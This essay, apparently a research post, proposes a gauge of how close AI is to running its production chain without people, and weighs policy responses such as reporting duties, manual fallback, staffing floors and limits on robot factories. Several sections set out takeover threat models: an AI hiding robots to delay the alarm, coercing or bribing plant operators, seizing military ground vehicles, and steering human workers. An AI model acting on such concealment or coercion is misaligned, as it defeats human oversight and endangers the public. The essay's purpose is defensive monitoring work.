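Even on Lee's schedule, a 1% alarm would leave only two to five years. Going from one robot to 100 million takes about 27 doublings, and going to a billion takes 30. To fit those into 10 to 20 years, the number of robots would have to double every four to nine months, which is as fast as the Epoch estimates or faster. Lee therefore disagrees with Cotra more about how long the world must wait for a good enough robot than about how fast the number would rise afterwards.

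General Motors' failed attempt at a factory without workers shows how badly people can misjudge whether machines are ready. According to The Economist, the company's chairman, Roger Smith, was planning the factory in 1985, two decades after General Motors became the first company to install a robotic arm. Costs ran far over budget. An alarm based on companies' plans would have gone off falsely, which one based on how long the factory ran without help would have avoided. But the robots failed largely because they could not tell what was in front of them, a kind of problem that AI has since reduced. Starship's trouble with maintenance is better evidence for Lee's view, because smarter software does not stop parts from wearing out.

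Forecasts of ordinary robot sales have a much better record. In September 2025 the International Federation of Robotics predicted that factories would install 575,000 industrial robots that year. They installed 603,000, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026), so the forecast was about 5% too low. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) gives the federation's latest predictions as 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The gauge would depend both on extending a steady trend by a year and on predicting when machines will manage a new kind of work, which is harder.

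### Two forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She bases this on companies automating physical and mental work at the same time, together with large gains in AI's general intelligence. Lee puts the chance of such a population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

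| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | Over 50% | Very low; 20 years is the earliest that seems plausible to him |
| Chance within 20 years | Not stated | Under 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Main obstacle | Robots' intelligence | Robots' bodies, especially their cost and repair |

Low readings on the gauge would not settle this argument for some time. Suppose that AI became self-sufficient at the beginning of 2036, ten years after Cotra's forecast. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would pass 1% of what AI needed in the middle of 2029. If it doubled every three months, it would not pass 1% until the spring of 2034, and annual statistics would not show this until September 2035, about three months before AI became self-sufficient. Low readings in 2030 would therefore be consistent with both Lee's forecast and a version of Cotra's in which robots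 multiply quickly.

Progress in robots' abilities could distinguish between the two sooner. Cotra says she would expect the robot route to take longer if the general-purpose robotics Google DeepMind has demonstrated stagnated over the next few years. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

### Whether automation comes before the danger or after it

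The calculation so far assumes that industry automates gradually while AI still needs people. If AI becomes capable first and companies then deploy it quickly, automation is a late sign. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay widespread use within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that few rules apply to AI companies' internal work and that these companies already automate as much of it as they can. If a supplier were slow to follow, an AI company could take over the supplier's part of the production.

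Suppose the number of robots grew from 1% to 100% of what AI needed in two years. It would double every 3.6 months, and annual statistics would give between 3 and 15 months of warning. Tests of what AI could do with a robot would give an earlier signal than a count of robots at work.

But Cotra also gives a reason to expect a longer warning. If AI needs several more years to acquire all the necessary abilities, she expects companies to automate much of the chain with earlier systems in the meantime, so the gauge would rise steadily. Whether the gauge gives early warning therefore depends on whether AI gains these abilities one at a time or nearly all at once.

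The time needed to build robots matters too. On Epoch's figures, human-run factories might be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after demand surged. In two years they could supply perhaps a few million, but not 100 million. A fast deployment is therefore much more plausible if Cotra is right that a relatively small number of machines could do without people.

AI could direct human workers before any of this. Forethought expects this stage to come first because it requires better AI but not better robots. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them as they worked. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold, because individual workers might become twice as productive, firms might become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs that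 AI had taken over.

Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can replace the workers affordably, though he doubts that people would put up with it. If they did, a gauge of industrial automation could be misleading, because it would show more people doing physical work than before even though AI was already deciding what they did. To notice this, researchers would have to record how many workers take instructions from AI and who can overrule it.

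### Hidden and dual-use robots

An AI that expected people to watch the gauge might try to build robots in secret. If it hid a fraction *h* of all robots, the alarm would go off log₂(1/(1 − *h*)) doublings late. That is one doubling if half are hidden and 3.3 doublings if 90% are hidden. An AI would have to hide 99% of all robots to remove the warning from a 1% alarm completely.

Concealment on that scale would be difficult at first, partly because humanoids need so many reducers. A secret factory making a million humanoids a year to the basic design in the Epoch report would need 6 million planetary reducers a year, twice current world output. Researchers could compare reducer sales with the number of robots that known factories make and investigate any large gap. This check would weaken as the reducer industry grew. After a 20-fold expansion, 6 million would be a tenth of world output,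 and an AI could also choose designs that needed fewer reducers.

A hidden programme could start with a small investment. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, investors put 13% of an economy's output each year into a fully automated sector, which grows as large as the rest of the economy in about five years. If they invest only 0.1% a year, it takes about twelve. The investment rate makes little difference because the sector reinvests everything it earns. The programme would become hard to hide long before the sector reached that size, but it would be easiest to hide in the early years, when a warning is most valuable.

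Openly built machines may be a greater problem than secret ones, since many have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Owners can refit a car plant to make robots in less than a year, and the plant contains no extra robots to count until they do. Armies are also buying more robots, which statistics on industrial robots do not include. In October 2026, participants on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 25% chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces would deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in a single year before 2031. They cited a figure of about 15,000 for Ukraine alone in 2025. An AI that seized such vehicles could use them to carry supplies or repair equipment, but armies have good reason to keep the vehicles' numbers and abilities secret.

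### Testing a gauge for an event that has never happened

Meteorologists can check a storm warning against hundreds of past storms, but there are no past AI takeovers to check this gauge against. Researchers can instead test the assumptions behind the gauge separately, starting with how fast machines are acquiring the abilities that AI would need.

Epoch AI and Metaculus have published a series of forecasting questions on robotics that is useful for this. In October 2026 the participants' combined estimates for steps towards general-purpose robots were:

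| Step | Estimate | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial robots can assemble IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
| Commercial robots can build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |
| An organisation or state launches a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031 | 60% chance | 21 |

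Researchers should shorten their estimates of warning time if robots can assemble furniture in 2027, and lengthen them if robots still can't in 2033. The forecasts come from small groups, however, and can change quickly. In October 2025, Metaculus participants gave a 41.9% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, they put the chance at 74%. Price alone is no longer much of a hurdle, since Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

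Researchers can score such forecasts once the outcome is known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the robot goes on sale in time, the 41.9% estimate scores 0.34 and the 74% estimate scores 0.07. If it doesn't, they score 0.18 and 0.55. Scores over many questions would show whose predictions about robotics deserve trust, but not whether those people were also right about takeover.

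Researchers could test the gauge more directly using its own readings. Before each survey, they could publish predictions of how long particular plants would run unattended and which tasks people would still do there. They could also check whether sites that now operate without staff, such as many electrical substations, had been running unattended for longer periods years before the last workers left. If unattended running time rose only in the final months, it would be a poor leading indicator.

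Exercises in which all staff withdraw, with a safety crew ready to step in, would test whether a plant with a high reading can run without people. Inspectors would first estimate from the plant's records how long it could run and how much it would produce, then compare the estimate with the result. They should also introduce faults, such as a broken pump or a missing delivery, because a week without problems would not show whether the plant could handle them.

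A few successful exercises would prove little about rare failures. To be 95% confident that a plant had less than a 10% chance of stopping within a month, inspectors would need 29 month-long exercises without a stoppage, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. They could spread these over similar plants, but few chip factories are alike and none could afford to take part often. Each plant would also still be receiving power, parts and materials from suppliers whose staff were working. Testing the whole chain at once would require withdrawing staff from every plant and supplier, so researchers would instead have to combine results from separate plants in a model and test at least some of the connections directly, for instance by withdrawing staff from a mine and its power station at the same time.

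## What policy could rest on the readings

For the gauge to go beyond published figures, a public body would need the legal power to demand records and order tests. Few companies would withdraw all their staff from a mine or a power station for a test because a researcher asked them to. Governments would also have to decide in advance which readings call for a response, who chooses the response, and how it ends if the reading was wrong.

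### Collecting the data

A national statistics office could run the survey. The US Census Bureau can already require companies to answer its questions, and some of its business surveys have asked about robots. But American law forbids the bureau from passing one company's answers to a regulator. That encourages honest answers, but it also means the bureau could report that unattended running time in chipmaking had doubled and still be unable to tell a regulator which factory to inspect.

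Inspectors would therefore need their own powers to read alarm logs, repair orders and records of remote help, visit without notice and order exercises. Safety regulators have similar powers within single industries. For example, federal law requires the US transport secretary to make rules "for every area of railroad safety", as the Eleventh Circuit explains in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). No regulator has such authority over the whole AI production chain, much of which lies outside any one country. A government would have to rely on treaties, trade records and satellite images to monitor foreign plants.

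Companies would be more tempted to distort the figures if a published number became a target. China's government, for example, planned to double the country's robot density between 2020 and 2025. A factory can help meet such a target by installing robots that do little or by moving its workers onto a contractor's payroll. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could instead keep one idle employee on site so that the plant never counted as unattended, or split the plant between two firms that each fell below the reporting threshold.

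Inspectors could make this harder by using records that companies keep for other purposes, such as payroll taxes, spare-parts orders and building entry logs. They could publish their definitions but not the list of plants they intend to visit. They would also have to protect this data, because a list of plants that run unattended and accept instructions over a network would be useful to an AI trying to seize them.

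### From a reading to a decision

The American train-crew rule shows how slowly a government can respond even to an obvious warning. In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and its cargo of crude oil exploded, killing 47 people. The following month, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, asked a committee to study crew sizes. The FRA proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019, lost a court case over the withdrawal in 2021, and issued a final rule in April 2024. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in August 2026, but the industry has asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

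The FRA took almost 11 years to get from the accident to a rule. An alarm that went off when 1% of the robots that AI needs existed would leave less than seven years until the rest did, even if their number only doubled each year. Legislators would therefore have to grant the necessary powers before the alarm went off.

They would also have to decide what evidence is enough. The FRA withdrew its proposal in 2019 because accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* criticizes the final rule for the same lack of evidence. The court still rejected the railroads' argument that the FRA should have gathered more data first, because judges only ask whether an agency acted reasonably within its powers. There will never be accident statistics for AI takeover, so a law would have to explicitly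 allow a regulator to act on the gauge's readings.

How high a reading should be before anyone acts depends on the cost of the response. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *e* the fraction of the harm that the response would prevent, *L* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of responding. The response is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

If one response costs a thousandth as much as another and prevents a tenth as much harm, it is worthwhile at a hundredth of the probability of takeover. Cheap measures such as extra reporting could therefore start automatically at a low reading, and elected politicians could decide on expensive ones at a higher reading.

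A false alarm is easier to undo if every measure expires on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The reading for lifting a measure should also be lower than the reading for imposing it, so that small fluctuations don't switch it on and off. When statisticians change a definition, as they did with China's manufacturing workforce, they should publish the reading under both definitions so that the change doesn't set off an alarm or hide one. Even with these rules, a company that had cancelled a factory because of a false alarm could not recover the lost years, though one that had only filed unnecessary reports would lose little.

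### Reporting duties for highly automated plants

The mildest response would require essential plants to report when they become able to run unattended for longer than a set time, such as a day. They would list the remaining human tasks, the people who help remotely and any AI system with control over the machinery.

The train-crew rule imposes a similar duty. A large railroad that wants to run trains with one person must submit a risk assessment, which the FRA opens to public comment for 60 days. The FRA approves the plan only if it would be at least as safe as using two people, and the railroad must then report safety and operating data every year. The company has to make the case for automating, so the regulator learns about the change before it happens.

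Reporting protects against surprise, but it would not stop an AI from doing anything. It would be fairly cheap. If 20,000 sites each spent half of one employee's time on it, at $100,000 a year per employee, the total would be $1 billion a year. Exemptions would be the easiest way to evade it. The train-crew rule, for instance, exempts trains that an operator drives by remote control, and a similar exemption here would hide the jobs that software could take over most suddenly.

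### Manual fallback

Manual fallback means keeping the equipment and skills that people need to run a plant when its automatic controls fail or someone hostile takes them over. Three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine had to use it in December 2015, when attackers broke into their control systems, opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. The attackers also damaged the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers again from the control room. American prosecutors later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence officers.

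Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, but the companies ran parts of the network manually for months. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour, and engineers again restored power by hand. The Ukrainian grid still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. A more modern grid might have taken longer to recover.

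The case influenced American policy. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch cited it when they proposed studying whether simpler devices, including hand-operated ones, could replace some of the grid's digital controls. Congress adopted their proposal in December 2019 as a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, but did not require utilities to install anything. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also ran exercises on Plum Island, near New York, in which crews had to restart an isolated grid during a simulated cyberattack.

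Manual fallback makes people less dependent on AI by raising the output they could achieve without it. In Cotra's terms, this delays parity. It does not delay adequacy, because the machines can still produce just as much without people. Manual fallback would be most useful against an AI that had seized control systems while people were still alive and able to reach the switches.

A requirement that plants be able to run without AI suits some industries better than others. People can close a breaker by hand, but they cannot position a silicon wafer accurately enough to print a modern chip, so a fab would have to fall back on running its machines with conventional software. The main cost is keeping trained crews and interrupting production for drills. A company could evade the requirement by keeping the backup controls but letting staff forget how to use them, so inspectors would have to watch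 staff operate them.

### Staffing floors

A staffing floor requires a minimum number of qualified people to be present or on duty. Governments and unions have made such rules for safety or to protect jobs, not to prevent AI takeover, and those purposes affect how the rules change as machines improve.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a fixed minimum number of operators for each shift at a nuclear plant. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the earlier rules required only one operator at the controls, with a senior operator at the plant or on call. Under the stricter rules, published in 1983, a plant with one running reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. The NRC expects such a plant to have enough licensed staff for five rotating shifts, or 20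 people.

New plants can now avoid this fixed number. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, describes Part 53, an optional alternative to the older rules. Applicants under Part 53 propose their own minimum crew. If a plant's safety depends on its operators' actions, the company has to support the number with studies of how people would work there. Under *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, "self-reliant" plants need only enough licensed staff to monitor the reactors continuously and keep someone responsible at all times. The NRC's guidance also allows one control room to run several sites and engineering advisers to work off-site.

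The train-crew rule allows a similar exemption. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and the rule now requires two unless a railroad can show that one is as safe. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the court discounted the railroads' predicted labour costs partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews. Reuters reports that the rule followed a campaign by unions and a 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, that spilled toxic chemicals. The rule has support across party lines, since the Biden administration issued it and BLET, a train drivers' union, thanked the Trump administration for defending it.

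A floor based on safety will therefore fall as automation becomes safer. A floor meant to guard against takeover would have to stay in place, and perhaps rise, even after the machines had an excellent safety record. Existing rules would need a new legal purpose to require such a floor.

The 2025 contract between dockworkers and employers on the US East and Gulf coasts is firmer. It runs until September 2030, prohibits equipment that works with no human involvement, and lets ports introduce partly automated machinery only with agreed job protections. But it is a private agreement that the two sides can renegotiate, and it covers only those ports.

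Rules on driverless trucks are moving towards requiring fewer people on board. California's governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to have state authorisation but not a driver. Federal rules had indirectly required a person on board, because somebody had to put out warning triangles when a truck stopped on the road. In October 2025 the federal regulator temporarily allowed Aurora to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

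Keeping one person on duty at each of the 20,000 important sites would take 100,000 employees. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 billion a year, only 1% of the $1 trillion assumed earlier for annual spending on AI. Binder calculates that mining accounts for about 1% of output in an automated economy, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Floors at small but essential stages could therefore be affordable.

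If machines can do all the work, employing a person does not make an AI depend on them. The benefit of employing someone comes from what they can notice, refuse to do or shut down. In 2013, after a crude-oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, a crew of several people took what a court called "heroic actions" to stop the fire from getting out of control. An employee hired only to meet a staffing quota might not have known what to do.

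### Real skill and resistance to coercion

Railways already have trouble with crews that meet the required number but may lack a necessary skill. WTOP News' *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews* (2026) reports that inspectors at two Texas railyards found crews struggling to understand operating bulletins and American regulations. Unions feared that these crews could not communicate properly in an emergency. A rule that the FRA proposed in July 2026 would tighten the language requirements. It would also bar candidates from using a system similar to cruise control during certification, so that they have to show they can handle the train themselves. The same principle could apply to any staffing floor, with operators keeping their licences only if they regularly ran the plant with its AI systems switched off.

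Regulators can also rescind such standards. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* shows that certification for other railway jobs was in doubt in the summer of 2026.

A skilled crew could still be a weakness if an AI threatened or bribed it. Cotra's concern about small numbers of coerced workers applies to staffing floors too, because an AI could use a list of licensed operators to identify whom to approach. The risk depends heavily on how many operators the AI would need. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning over each operator, independently of the others. If any one of four can run the plant alone, the AI has a 94% chance of finding a helper, compared with a 6% chance of success if all four have to cooperate.

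It would therefore help if keeping a plant running took several people but any one of them could stop it. Part 53 already requires half of this, since operators must be able to start shutting down a reactor immediately from wherever they work. The arithmetic is optimistic, however, because a single threat could frighten all four people at once. Sabotage would also become easier. Because a mistaken shutdown could cut off a hospital's power, the method suits robot factories better than power stations.

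### Keeping AI out of selected controls

Governments could also bar AI systems from controlling a few essential stages, such as operating grid switches, servicing chip-printing machines or running robot factories. An AI that took over elsewhere would then have to break into these stages or persuade people to run them for it.

The rules for nuclear plants again come close to a precedent. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows only licensed people to operate a reactor's controls, with limited exceptions, and requires a plant to keep its approved level of staff until the fuel has been permanently removed. But Part 53 also lets designers assign safety functions to automation. A ban meant to prevent takeover would have to distinguish AI that can form plans from a simple program that opens a valve when the pressure rises.

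A ban would do the most harm where AI is already useful, as in TSMC's fabs, whose output would fall without it. Letting AI give advice but not commands would be more practical, though this restriction is also the easiest to evade, because an operator who approves a hundred recommendations an hour will soon stop reading them. Inspectors could test for this by inserting deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the operator rejects. Physical separation is stronger, because an AI cannot take over a control that has no connection to its network, although it could still deceive the person using the control.

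### Limits on robot factories

The most direct way to slow self-sufficiency would be to limit how many robots factories can build. If factories may build *C* robots a year and each lasts *T* years, there can never be more than *C* × *T* robots. A limit of 1 million a year and a working life of ten years would hold the total at 10 million. But if AI needed only 5 million to be self-sufficient, it would have them after five years, so the limit would have to be below 500,000 a year. Factories already install more industrial robots than that each year, so a workable limit would have to apply only to general-purpose robots, and manufacturers would try to argue that theirs were not general-purpose.

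A tax would be less effective, because even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips does little to slow growth in Binder's model. Requiring people to work in robot factories would also do little, because by Epoch's staffing figures a factory could make 80 to 250 humanoids a year per worker.

Refusing to burn fossil fuels might achieve more than either. Binder estimates that an automated economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. If the number of robots grew at the same pace, a 1% alarm would leave about 13 years instead of 6.6.

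Any effective limit would hold back cheap robot labour, which could do a great deal of good. Forethought expects it to help relieve hunger and disease, and Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone could live as well as a wealthy American does now. Delaying these benefits by even a year would harm many people, so a limit would need much stronger evidence than a reporting duty would.

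### Policies that encourage automation

Governments mostly want industry to automate faster, and they track robots as a measure of competitiveness. China has the most ambitious programme for mines. In 2024 its mine safety regulator and six other government bodies set targets for 2026, including having machines do at least 30% of dangerous or heavy jobs in coal mines and cutting the number of people underground in all mines by more than 10%. They also called for a group of mines with no more than 50 people on each shift.

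The United States has similar aims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed government investment in robotics and asked officials to find the supply problems holding back American robot makers. Two months later, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. The concern was too much reliance on foreign robots, not the prospect of soon having too many domestic ones.

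The Chinese programme also has a strong moral case. Coal mining accidents killed nearly 7,000 people in China in 2002, according to official figures. The number has since fallen to a few hundred a year, though much of the fall came from closing small mines and enforcing safety rules. A staffing floor that sent people back underground would lead to more deaths. At the death rate in American mining, keeping 100,000 people in such jobs would lead to between 10 and 20 deaths a year.

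Most of those deaths are avoidable, because the people a floor requires could work in a control room on the surface instead of beside the rock face, with the power to stop the machines and training to restart them. This would protect less against takeover, since an AI might cut the connection between the control room and the mine, but for dangerous work that is probably worth accepting. Automation also takes away miners' wages, but a floor meant to prevent takeover would save only a small share of those jobs.

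### Whether production would move elsewhere

Binder doubts that regulation could stop an automated economy from growing. If one American state kept robots out, he argues, companies would build in another. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and Binder expects that at least one would go ahead.

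Small delays could also have large military consequences. When an economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, discusses why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this kind of growth, and whether such a government could lose the race to build AGI but still come to dominate industry. If so, limits that only democracies adopted could leave the world less safe.

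Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, comments that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if the explosion is possible and profitable, a government has to consider what its rivals will do.

A better reply is that the objection applies more to some of the five responses than to others. No company would move a power station abroad to avoid manual drills, and few would leave a country over a monthly report. Limits on robot factories are the most vulnerable, because a factory can be built almost anywhere and the lost profits would be huge. These limits would work only if the main industrial countries agreed to them. It might help that few countries can make advanced chips, since a country that allowed unlimited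 robots would still need chips to run them. This would help less if older chips were good enough.

When applied to AI takeover, Binder's argument is stronger in one respect than he makes it. An AI needs only one complete production chain, so a single permissive country could be enough. National rules could still gain time and protect the plants they cover, but they could not guarantee that AI stays dependent on people.

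### What a low reading does not justify

A low reading does not justify postponing other safety work, and Cotra warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient. Alignment measures are meant to give AI the goals people intend, and control measures are meant to prevent harm even if its goals are wrong. Both take time to develop and are needed against an AI that rules through human workers or attacks without caring whether it survives.

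High readings can justify extra precautions, but precautions that exist for other reasons should stay in place when readings are low. Suppose that 40% of the risk of takeover came from AIs that would wait until they could do without people. Even if the gauge showed for certain that no AI could yet do without people, the other 60% of the risk would remain. A company should therefore not be able to cite a low reading as a reason to test a new model less thoroughly, and a government should not use one to relax rules on cybersecurity or on who may give AI systems control of weapons.

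Governments also shouldn't wait for AIs to become completely self-sufficient before responding to the gauge. In her interview with Lee, Cotra calls complete self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker milestones, such as those based on how many people a given population of AIs still needs, to be more useful for policy.

### An illustrative set of triggers

The table below is an illustration, not a proposal. It assumes that the production chain has 50 essential stages and that AI would need 5 million robots, each able to do a worker's job. Both numbers are invented. Either sign alone moves the response up a level, but the response moves down only after both signs have stayed below that level for two surveys in a row. Correcting a mistake in the data lifts the response at once.

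Suppose a monthly count finds 60,000 capable robots, which is above the warning level of 50,000. The regulator imposes staffing floors within 30 days and audits a sample of the robots. If the audit shows that half of them can only perform in demonstrations, the true number is 30,000, and the floors end. If the audit confirms the count and the number is doubling every six months, it will reach 5 million in about 38 months. The alarm level would be about 18 months away, which would be enough time to negotiate with other countries.

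| Level | Stages that run without people | Capable robots | Response | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fewer than 10 for a week | Under 5,000 | Annual reports and manual drills on the grid | Already in law | Permanent |
| Watch | At least 10 for a week | 5,000 | Monthly reports and unannounced inspections | Nobody; it starts automatically | After a year, unless the reading persists |
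| Warning | At least 25 for a month | 50,000 | Staffing floors, and no AI control of grid switching or robot factories | The regulator, within 30 days | After a year, unless the regulator renews it |
| Alarm | More than 40 for a month | 500,000 | Limits on new robot factories, coordinated with other countries | The head of government, with a vote in the legislature within 90 days | After six months, unless the legislature renews it |
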